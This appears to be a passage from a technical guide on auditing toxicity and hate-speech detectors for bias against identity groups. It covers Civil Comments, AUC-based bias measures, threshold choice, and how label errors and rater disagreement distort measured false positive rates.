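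Groups that attract more hate probably also attract more comments objecting to it, which a detector may mistake for hate. A detector could therefore pass every swap test, giving each sentence the same score whichever group it names, and still wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless comments about Muslims than about Christians.

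## Real comments labelled by people, and the measures computed from them

An auditor needs real comments with reference labels to measure how often a detector wrongly flags what people actually write about a group. Jigsaw published a large set of these, Civil Comments, in 2019. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset along with several new measures of bias.

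Civil Comments contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, and crowd workers rated all of them for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which groups each comment mentioned, choosing from a list of genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities. Raters can identify comments that a word search would miss, because they can see that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people.

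The data has three limitations. Jigsaw used models to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling, so that raters would often see comments that mentioned a group. The comments these models missed may differ from those they selected. The raters followed Perspective's published guidelines, which probably favours Perspective in comparisons with detectors that define toxicity differently. The toxicity label doesn't record whom a comment attacks, so a comment that mentions gay people and insults a politician counts as a toxic comment that mentions gay people.

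### Unequal shares of toxic comments

Toxicity is much more common in comments about some groups than in others.

| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Any subject (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% |

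These shares, known as base rates, distort comparisons of accuracy and of the share of comments flagged. They don't directly affect the false positive rate, but they still affect it indirectly.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of toxic comments and 80% of its flags are correct, for comments in general and for comments about homosexuality. Of 1,000 comments in general, 80 are toxic. The detector catches 64 of them and also flags 16 of the 920 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.7%. Of 1,000 comments about homosexuality, about 284 are toxic. The detector catches 227 of them and also flags 57 of the 716 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 8%.

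The company could truthfully say that the detector's flags are equally reliable for both sets of comments, even though an auditor could correctly report that it wrongly flags harmless comments about homosexuality more than four times as often as harmless comments in the other set. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general result that an imperfect classifier cannot have equal precision (the share of its flags that are correct), equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once if base rates differ.

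A gap in false positive rates can arise even if the detector makes sensible use of all the information it has. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) relays an example about predicting which thieves will reoffend. Professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10% of the time, so the system predicts that every professional will reoffend and that no amateur will. Although it treats professionals the same in every group, its false positive rate is 53% in a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and 1% in a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs.

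The same could happen with comments if those about one group include more borderline cases. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that it is hard to tell from error rates whether a gap reflects discrimination or a difference in the groups' underlying risks. The gap still matters, because people who write harmless comments about the group have more of them flagged. But a gap on real comments, unlike one in a controlled test, doesn't prove that the detector is reacting to the identity term.

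### Why a good score within each group can hide the problem

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that, unlike the false positive rate, don't depend on the threshold. They started from AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. Random scores would give 0.5. Since each comparison uses one toxic and one harmless comment, AUC does not depend directly on the base rate.

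Calculating AUC separately for the comments about each group can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues showed this with an invented detector and comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". The detector gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", whether they are toxic or harmless. Within each set of comments, it still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three words.

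On the three sets combined, the AUC is only 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" score higher than many toxic comments with "tall" or "average". A website that used one threshold for all comments would wrongly flag many of the harmless "short" ones. From the combined AUC alone, an auditor could suspect a problem but couldn't tell which word was responsible.

The same thing happens with real data. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model to predict reoffending from data about criminal defendants. Its AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). But the model correctly ranked a Black defendant who had not reoffended against a white defendant who had only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it was right 81% of the time.

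Some auditors still use the difference in AUC within groups. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate it with few queries, and they argue that measures of this kind capture disparities across all possible thresholds. But the difference doesn't capture a uniform shift in one group's scores, so it would be zero in the example with "tall" and "short".

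### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC to solve this problem. To calculate it for a group, the auditor combines a sample of comments about the group with an equally large sample from the whole dataset and calculates one AUC for the mixture. In their example, pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", correctly singling out the word with the problem.

In 2019 the same Jigsaw researchers published *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which warns that the measure can obscure bias unless the auditor carefully controls the shares of toxic and harmless texts. The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. The toxic comment in each comparison can come from either half of the mixture, and so can the harmless one. Only one of the four combinations directly reflects false positives on the group: a toxic comment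 from the general half against a harmless comment from the group's half. If *p* is the share of toxic comments in the whole dataset and *p<sub>g</sub>* is their share in comments about the group, this combination has a weight of

w = *p* / (*p* + *p<sub>g</sub>*) × (1 − *p<sub>g</sub>*) / (2 − *p* − *p<sub>g</sub>*)

For a group whose comments are 8% toxic, like Civil Comments overall, the weight is 25%. For comments about homosexuality, which are 28.38% toxic, it is about 10%. If this AUC is 0.75 for both groups and the other three are all 0.95, pinned AUC is 0.90 for the first group and 0.93 for the second. The detector has the same problem with both groups, but the problem looks smaller for the group whose comments are more often toxic.

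A second difficulty is that pinned AUC averages effects that can cancel out. If a detector gives all comments about a group higher scores, it becomes worse at separating harmless comments about the group from toxic comments about other things, but better at separating toxic comments about the group from harmless comments about other things.

The first defect did not affect Jigsaw's original results, because half of the template sentences for each term were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC in their 2025 audit of commercial services because they considered it the most reliable measure of its kind. They also avoided the first defect, by making the test data for each group half toxic and half harmless. The second defect remains in balanced data, so a low pinned AUC doesn't show whether a detector flags too much or too little.

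### Measures that separate the errors

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with several measures, each of which compares a different pair of comment sets. In the measures' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless. "Subgroup" means the comments that mention a given group, and "background" means all the others.

The following scores are invented. Each subgroup score is 0.15 higher than the corresponding background score.

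| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Subgroup | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.75 |

Subgroup AUC is the ordinary AUC computed within the group. The subgroup's toxic comment scores 0.75, higher than both of its harmless comments, so subgroup AUC is 1. The background's AUC is also 1. As in Dixon's example, neither AUC shows the shift.

BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC is the probability that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless subgroup comment. Here the toxic background comment, at 0.60, scores higher than the harmless subgroup comment at 0.35 but lower than the one at 0.65, so BPSN AUC is 0.5. Of the three AUCs, this is the most closely related to the false positive rate. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic background comments, so a threshold low enough to catch the toxic comments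 will also catch many harmless ones.

BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a toxic subgroup comment scores higher than a harmless background comment. The toxic subgroup comment scores 0.75, higher than both harmless background comments (0.20 and 0.50), so the value is 1. A low value would suggest that the detector misses toxic comments about the group.

The average equality gap compares harmless comments with harmless comments, or toxic comments with toxic comments:

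Negative gap = ½ − P(a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless subgroup comment)

Positive gap = ½ − P(a toxic background comment scores higher than a toxic subgroup comment)

Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither set tends to score higher, and a value above zero means that the detector tends to give the subgroup higher scores. The example has four pairs of harmless comments, and the background comment scores higher in only one (0.50 against 0.35), so the negative gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The toxic background comment scores lower than the toxic subgroup comment, so the positive gap is 0.5, the maximum.

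Besides the probability form, Borkan and colleagues define the positive gap as an area between two curves. They state that the two definitions are equivalent, but the area formula they print has the opposite sign. Their published results follow the probability form, so anyone recalculating these figures should use that form.

The gap can detect a shift in scores that the AUCs miss. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, the detector gave a subgroup slightly higher scores, but the scores of toxic and harmless comments hardly overlapped. BPSN AUC was 0.99, while both gaps were 0.42. A well-chosen threshold would still have separated nearly all the comments correctly, so a large gap is a reason to look further but doesn't by itself mean many false positives.

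In another simulation, the subgroup's scores were more spread out than the background's but had the same averages. All three AUCs were 1.0 and the gaps were within 0.02 of zero. Some thresholds would still have flagged harmless comments from the subgroup and none from the background. An auditor would notice this only by plotting the scores or calculating false positive rates at several thresholds.

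All of these measures require only scores, reference labels and a record of which comments mention the group, so an outsider with query access can calculate them. They are still in use, including for prompted language models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) computes the three AUCs on 4,141 comments, then averages each measure across all groups. The averages make models easier to compare, but an auditor who wants to know which group the detector treats badly needs the separate values.

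### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth. Jigsaw built the sixth by adding harmless texts to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues had done. Perspective is about to close, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how the choice of measure and test data affects the conclusion.

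The first test used 77,000 template sentences. The table gives results for seven of the 50 terms.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Negative gap, first model | Negative gap, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
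| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first model's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was worse than chance, meaning that more than half the time the model scored a harmless sentence containing the word higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The sixth model did much better on this measure.

The results are less favourable on the negative gap, which barely changed for "gay" and grew for "bisexual" and "black". Harmless sentences containing "gay" still nearly always scored higher than other harmless sentences, but they outscored fewer toxic sentences than before. The update would probably have helped a website with a high threshold, but one with a low threshold could still have flagged far more harmless sentences about gay people than about straight people.

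The template test understated the problem. Both models had lower AUCs on real comments than on templates, and their results varied more between groups. The groups with the worst results on real comments broadly matched the terms with the worst results in templates. Bias towards high scores was greatest for comments about Black, homosexual and Jewish people, and smallest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

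On real comments of fewer than 100 characters, the sixth model did better than the first for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training texts. Across comments of all lengths, the two models differed much less. Borkan and colleagues suggest that the changes may not have carried over to longer comments, which is plausible because Jigsaw had concentrated the extra texts on short comments, where it had found the greatest imbalance. But the first model had also been less biased on longer comments, so there was less to improve. Template sentences are all short, so a template test could not have shown that the improvement varied with comment length.

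### When someone has to choose a threshold

A website that removes or holds comments uses a particular threshold, and a measure that averages over all thresholds can be misleading about what happens at that one. The clearest example is in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, for which Surana (2026) trained small language models on Civil Comments. One was trained in the ordinary way, and another was trained with more weight on comments from rarer combinations of group and label.

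With ordinary training, the overall AUC was 0.940, but BPSN AUC was only 0.764 for comments about Black people, 0.780 for white people and 0.801 for gay and lesbian people. It was 0.912 for comments about Christians. The reweighted training raised BPSN AUC for every group Surana reported, so it reduced the bias by this measure. However, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.9, which is the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.9, rose sharply.

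| Comments about | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | False positive rate at 0.9, ordinary | False positive rate at 0.9, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Reweighting had moved most harmless comments closer to zero but pushed a few to the top of the scale. BPSN AUC averages over all pairs of comments, so it improved despite those few high scores. A website that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would have been better off with the model that had not been reweighted, even though its BPSN AUC was worse. The samples are small (the test set had only 129 comments about gay and lesbian people, including toxic ones, so 6.4% is at most eight comments), but the same thing happened for all three groups.

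Detectors with similar AUCs can also make very different errors if the provider or the auditor has set their thresholds differently. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had an AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments and Amazon's service had 97.4%. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments and missed 20.9% of toxic ones, while Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% and missed 8.1%. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly subtle, machine-written statements about groups, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9%. At the threshold used, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

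Equal AUCs for two groups don't guarantee equal error rates at any particular threshold. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows that they guarantee equality only at some threshold, which isn't known in advance. In the paper's example, a bank's creditworthy customers in two groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower, but a threshold of 0.85 would reject 30% of creditworthy customers in one group and 60% in the other. The rates are equal at 0.72, but the bank would then also lend to about a quarter of the bad borrowers. Similarly, equal BPSN AUCs don't guarantee equal false positive rates at any particular threshold.

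AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no one would choose. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) adds that these weights depend on where each model's scores fall, so the AUCs of two detectors are averages over different mixtures of uses. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, shows two detectors with the same AUC. With false positive rates of up to 10%, one can catch 80% of the positive cases and the other only 50%.

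For an audit of false positives, the best main result is therefore usually each group's false positive rate at the threshold the website uses. If the auditor doesn't know that threshold, or customers use many different ones, it makes sense to report the rates at several plausible thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. BPSN AUC and the negative gap are less suitable as the only evidence that a detector is fair, but they are useful additions, especially if a website uses the scores to decide which comments moderators read first, because the ranking then matters more than any single threshold.

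### When the detector returns only yes or no

If a service returns a flag without a score, statistical software will still calculate an AUC, but Muschelli (2019) warns in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that the result can be misleading. With only two possible outputs, many pairs of comments are tied, so the AUC depends heavily on how ties are counted. In Muschelli's example, the AUC is 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as nothing. Most software counts them as half, but one Stata command gave the lower figure.

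With ties counted as half, the AUC is the average of two ordinary rates: the share of toxic texts that the detector flags and the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone. Applied to the measures above, this gives

BPSN AUC = ½ × (TPR<sub>background</sub> + 1 − FPR<sub>subgroup</sub>)

Negative gap = ½ × (FPR<sub>subgroup</sub> − FPR<sub>background</sub>)

where TPR is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. The negative gap is now simply half the difference between two false positive rates. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about a group and 3% of the others, the negative gap is 0.035. Neither measure adds anything about false positives that the rates themselves don't show, and the rates are easier to understand.

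An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers can still measure the false positive rate at the provider's threshold, but can't see how close the unflagged harmless comments came to it. With the six invented scores above and a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags none of the four harmless comments, so both groups' false positive rates are zero. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.55, the detector flags one of the two harmless subgroup comments and neither of the harmless background ones. An auditor with the scores could have predicted this, but one without them would have to rerun the whole test after the change.

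## How errors and disagreement in the labels change the result

An audit treats its reference labels as correct, but labels for real comments come from people, who make mistakes and disagree with each other. If annotators make more mistakes about one group than another, an audit can report a gap that the detector doesn't have or miss a real one.

### Hateful texts that raters labelled harmless

Suppose the raters overlooked some hate. A detector that flags one of the overlooked texts is right, but the audit counts a false positive. Let e<sub>g</sub> be the share of the texts labelled harmless about group *g* that are really hateful, and TPR the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. Then

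Measured FPR(*g*) = (1 − e<sub>g</sub>) × FPR(*g*) + e<sub>g</sub> × TPR(*g*)

The first term covers wrong flags on harmless texts, and the second covers correct flags on hateful ones. The formula assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent of the detector's scores, given whether a text is truly hateful. This means the detector is as likely to flag a hateful text that raters overlooked as any other hateful text.

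The table applies the formula to a hypothetical detector that flags 5% of harmless texts and 80% of hateful ones, whichever group they mention. For each group, raters have labelled 1,000 texts harmless.

| | Group A (e = 2%) | Group B (e = 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Really harmless | 980 | 880 |
| Really harmless and flagged | 49 | 44 |
| Really hateful | 20 | 120 |
| Really hateful and flagged | 16 | 96 |
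| All flagged texts | 65 | 140 |
| Measured false positive rate | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| True false positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The audit would report that the detector wrongly flags texts about group B more than twice as often as texts about group A, although the detector treats the two groups alike.

Label errors add e<sub>g</sub> × (TPR − FPR) to the true false positive rate, so they inflate the measured rate more when the detector is better. A perfect detector would have a measured rate of exactly e<sub>g</sub>, which is 2% for group A and 12% for group B. If 3% of the "harmless" labels were wrong, a detector with a true rate of 1% and a TPR of 95% would have a measured rate of 3.8%. About three quarters of its apparent false positives would be hateful posts that raters had mislabeled as harmless.

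This can happen even if raters are equally careful about every group. Suppose they miss one in five toxic comments on any subject and never call a harmless comment toxic. Suppose also that 8% of comments in general are toxic, and 28% of those about gay people, which are roughly the shares that raters found in Civil Comments. Then 1.7% of all comments labelled harmless will really be toxic, compared with 7.2% of those about gay people. For the detector in the table, the measured false positive rates would be 6.3% and 10.4%. The group that attracts more abuse will seem to suffer more false positives because more of the comments labelled harmless are really toxic.

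The independence assumption is probably too simple, because subtle hate is hard for both people and detectors to recognize. If the detector caught only 30% of the hateful texts that raters missed, the measured rates in the table would be 5.5% and 8.0%, so the false gap would shrink but not disappear.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out what can be said without that assumption. They studied tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Court data record arrests and not offences, so some people who count as not having reoffended did reoffend, much as some texts labelled harmless are hateful. Rewritten in terms of e<sub>g</sub>, with *m* for the measured rate, their limits are

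(*m* − e<sub>g</sub>) / (1 − e<sub>g</sub>) ≤ FPR(*g*) ≤ *m* / (1 − e<sub>g</sub>)

The true rate is at the lower limit if the detector flagged every mislabelled text, and at the upper limit if it flagged none of them. The limits are 4.6% and 6.6% for group A, and 2.3% and 15.9% for group B. These ranges overlap, so an auditor who knew how many labels were wrong, but not which ones, could not tell which group the detector treats worse. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) states that label error in the test data makes a fairness audit unreliable.

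### Mistakes that raters and detector share

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and label harmless texts hateful. The effect on the measured false positive rate depends on whether the detector also flags those texts.

If a detector wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless texts about a group, its true false positive rate is 10%. But if the raters share the detector's bias and label 80 of those 100 texts hateful, only 920 texts are labelled harmless. The detector flagged 20 of these, so the measured rate is 2.2%. The other 80 wrong flags count as correct detections, which also makes the detector look better at catching hate.

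If the raters had mislabelled a random 80 of the 1,000 texts as hateful, about eight of them would have been among the 100 that the detector flagged. The measured false positive rate would be 92 out of 920, which is still 10%. Random over-labelling therefore has little effect on this measure, but if raters mislabel the same texts that the detector wrongly flags, their errors can hide most of the false positives. This is a serious possibility whenever the detector was trained on labels from people similar to the test's raters, following similar instructions.

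Wrong labels can make a classifier appear fair by other measures too. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of the labels for one group are wrong. The classifier finds 50% of the positive cases in both groups when judged by the recorded labels, but when judged by the true labels it finds 67% in the group with the wrong labels and 50% in the other.

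Access to the model's weights corrects neither kind of error. An engineer with the weights can investigate why a text scored 0.8, but the weights contain no independent information about whether the text is hateful. Development records are more useful because they may show who labelled the training data and what instructions the labellers had. With that information, an auditor can choose test raters who are less likely to repeat the same mistakes.

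### How much labels depend on the rater

Raters can label the same text differently when they have different information about it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed this for African-American English. They took 1,351 tweets from two widely used collections and recruited a separate group of raters for each of three conditions. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw a program's estimate of its dialect, and the third got instructions that encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per condition.

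| Ratings of tweets in African-American English | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to whether it could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes" to whether it offends the rater | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column were statistically significant except the effect of dialect information on whether raters were offended themselves. About 75% of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues point out that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can change a large share of the labels, but it can't show which set of labels is right.

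The same study trained a classifier on each collection. One classifier wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English, compared with 9.0% of those in English that the program associated with white users. The collection's own raters had judged which tweets were inoffensive. If they were too quick to take offence at the dialect, as the experiment suggests, the classifier will have learned some of their mistakes and the audit will have counted those mistakes as correct. In that case, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

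These results concern dialect, but raters' beliefs also affect how they label texts about a group. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and filled in questionnaires, including one that measured racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on it tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate posts in African-American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. Conservative raters in that study rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist.

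The same raters could raise some false-positive counts in an audit and lower others. If they labeled anti-Black posts harmless, the audit would count correct flags on text about Black people as false positives. Raters might also label harmless posts in African-American English offensive, and the audit would then miss false positives on text that Black people are more likely to write.

The researchers also looked for signs that Perspective's scores reflected particular raters' views. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). They infer that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts as the high-scoring raters do. This inference seems too strong, because a higher correlation shows closer agreement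 about which posts are worse than others, not that the scores are too low. The researchers call the analysis a pilot.

### Raters who belong to the group

One response is to ask the people a text is about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave 25,500 comments from Civil Comments to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. A third of the comments were chosen for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

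The pools differed little on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool could be due to chance. But disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean rating differed from each of the other pools' by at least one point on a four-point scale, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity. The study had no second control pool, so it can't show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation between any two sets of five people.

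Two of the comments with the largest differences show what this means for an audit.

| Comment | Perspective score | Control raters who called it toxic | LGBTQ raters who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour | 0.74 | None | All |
| Objects to blaming a man's conduct on his being gay | 0.77 | 80% | None |

At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flags both comments. By the control pool's labels, the first flag is a false positive and the second is correct. The LGBTQ pool's labels reverse this. The false positive rate on these two comments is the same under both sets of labels, so it doesn't show the disagreement. Each pool labels one comment harmless, and Perspective flags it. Two audits could therefore report identical rates while counting entirely different comments as false positives.

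*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,822 posts about eight groups. Most of the posts are machine-written statements with an invented conversation around them. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people and Black people, but more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. If members' judgements are the standard, outsiders' labels would tend to hide a detector's false positives for the first four groups and add spurious ones for Asian people. Adding the conversation also changed some labels, so a test may be unfair if the raters saw the conversation but the detector was given only the post.

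Suvarna and colleagues argue that members' labels should be the gold standard. Their evidence includes an experiment in which a model trained on members' labels was right 75.2% of the time, against 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on both. However, they scored all three against members' labels, which gives the first model an advantage. The test set has 669 posts, so its lead over the model trained on both is about two posts.

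Some of the same researchers reached a more sceptical conclusion in a later study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). They asked 21 people to rate posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement across the questions was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.15 for the slur aimed at gay people, 0.06 for the one aimed at Black people and 0.21 for the one aimed at women. The raters were few and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they are evidence against the idea that a community has one view of such posts.

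The raters also said whether they would want each post reported if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. For the slur against Black people, the share of raters who wanted a post reported differed from Perspective's score by 0.42 on average when they imagined a Black author, and by 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black. The words were the same in both cases, so the text alone does not determine the correct label for posts like these, and an auditor with query access can normally send only text.

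### Language models as labellers

Human ratings cost money and expose raters to abuse, so auditors may be tempted to get their reference labels from a language model. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered ten questions about comments that people had already rated. The questions ran from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The analysis separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater says so:

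log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub> − β

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks answer *k* instead of the next milder one. θ is the comment's hatefulness according to human raters, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's general tendency to give milder answers, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*. β measures how much stronger that tendency is for a particular model when the comment targets a particular group. If β is zero for every group, the difference between the model's standard and that of human raters is the same whichever group is targeted.

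All nine models had a lower threshold than the median human rater for finding signs of hate, though in a larger set of 33, the more capable models tended to have higher thresholds than the less capable ones. The threshold also varied by target group, with a β that differed significantly from zero in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the threshold was generally higher in the more capable models and lower in the less capable ones.

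These departures from human ratings don't establish that the models are wrong, because the human ratings may themselves be biased. But an audit that uses a model for its labels will inherit that model's standards. If the labeller and the detector are both language models that too often label text about Muslims as hateful, the audit won't count the mistakes they share, as described above. The prompt also affects the labels. Reversing the order of the ten questions made four of the models clearly less likely to give hateful ratings, and *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that assigning a model different personality types changes its judgements of hate speech. An auditor who uses model labels should at least check a sample for each group against human ratings, and should avoid using a labeller closely related to the detector.

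### When the detector and the benchmark define hate differently

Some apparent errors arise because the detector and the reference labels apply different criteria. In Wang and Song's test, most of the errors shared by all four models came from flagging general abuse, which HateCheck does not count as hate.

The formula for label errors also applies when the benchmark and the detector use different definitions. Let d<sub>g</sub> be the share of texts about group *g* that are harmless by the benchmark's definition but abusive by the detector's. Suppose the detector flags 90% of those texts and 3% of texts that are harmless by both definitions. If d<sub>g</sub> is 10% for one group and 2% for another, the measured false positive rates are 11.7% and 4.7%. The rates differ because the benchmark contains a larger share of general abuse for the first group. No label is wrong, so more careful raters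 would not remove the gap.

Raters often disagree about which posts are hateful. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset whose raters sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". An auditor who counts offensive posts as harmless will therefore test on different texts, and get a different false positive rate, than one who leaves them out.

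The wording of the question can reverse the difference between groups of raters, so a finding that one group is stricter than another holds only for the question asked. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the control pool was less likely than the African American pool to see identity attacks and threats, but more likely to see insults.

Goyal and colleagues also report that Perspective's toxicity score had an AUC of 0.974 on Civil Comments but 0.664 on HateCheck. One likely reason is that Civil Comments uses Perspective's own definition of toxicity and HateCheck doesn't. But HateCheck's sentences are also deliberately difficult, and we can't tell from these two figures alone how much each difference contributes.

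An auditor can reduce the mismatch between a detector's definition and the benchmark's by choosing the output that best fits the benchmark, such as a score for identity attacks instead of general toxicity. With a prompted language model, the auditor can put the benchmark's definition in the prompt, though this tests the model under the auditor's policy rather than a platform's. The safest texts for comparing detectors are those that are harmless under all the definitions being compared, such as a plain statement of someone's religion.

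### Getting better reference labels

The easiest way to correct for hate that raters missed is to recheck the apparent false positives. In the example at the start, the detector flagged 140 of the texts about group B that raters had labelled harmless. A careful second reading would find that 96 of them are hateful. Removing those leaves 44 wrong flags among 904 texts, or 4.9%, very close to the true 5%. Reviewers should also read some unflagged texts, without knowing which texts were flagged, so that they don't defer to the detector. They need to recheck flagged texts labelled hateful too, to find harmless ones that both the raters and the detector mistook for hate.

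An auditor who can't recheck the labels can still calculate how much e<sub>g</sub> would have to differ between the groups for label errors alone to explain a measured gap. If the independence assumption holds and the detector treats both groups alike, that difference is the gap divided by (TPR − FPR). For the same detector, a gap of 7.5 points would require a difference of 10 points. If a difference that large is implausible, label errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

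Controlled sentences largely avoid the problem because they take their labels from their templates. If a badly chosen template gives the wrong label, it does so for every group, so the error affects all the measured rates in much the same way and is less likely to create a gap between them. But these sentences can't represent the comments whose labels people dispute.

For real comments, using more raters per text helps if their mistakes are independent. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, the majority label is wrong 10.4% of the time with three raters, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven. If raters are wrong because they share a belief, adding more raters who share it only makes the wrong label look more certain. Carelessness also doesn't explain all disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on a different language task in which disagreement persisted as more people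 gave ratings.

Testing only on texts that raters agree on would make the labels more reliable but the test easier. Muhumuza and colleagues found that their models were correct on about 80% of posts with full agreement and about 58% of the rest. An auditor can keep the disputed texts by giving them partial weight, so a comment that 60% of raters call harmless counts as 0.6 of a harmless comment. This avoids treating a narrow majority as certain, although the weights still depend on who the raters are.

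An auditor can show how disagreement between raters affects the result by reporting it under several sets of labels. Goyal and colleagues published every rating with the rater's pool, so an auditor can calculate the false positive rate on the same comments three times, once with each pool's labels. If comments about gay people have a higher rate than other comments under all three sets, the finding doesn't depend on whose judgement the auditor prefers. If the gap appears with only one set, the auditor should say so and report which comments cause the difference. Reporting only the average would hide a disagreement that a platform has to resolve when it writes its rules.

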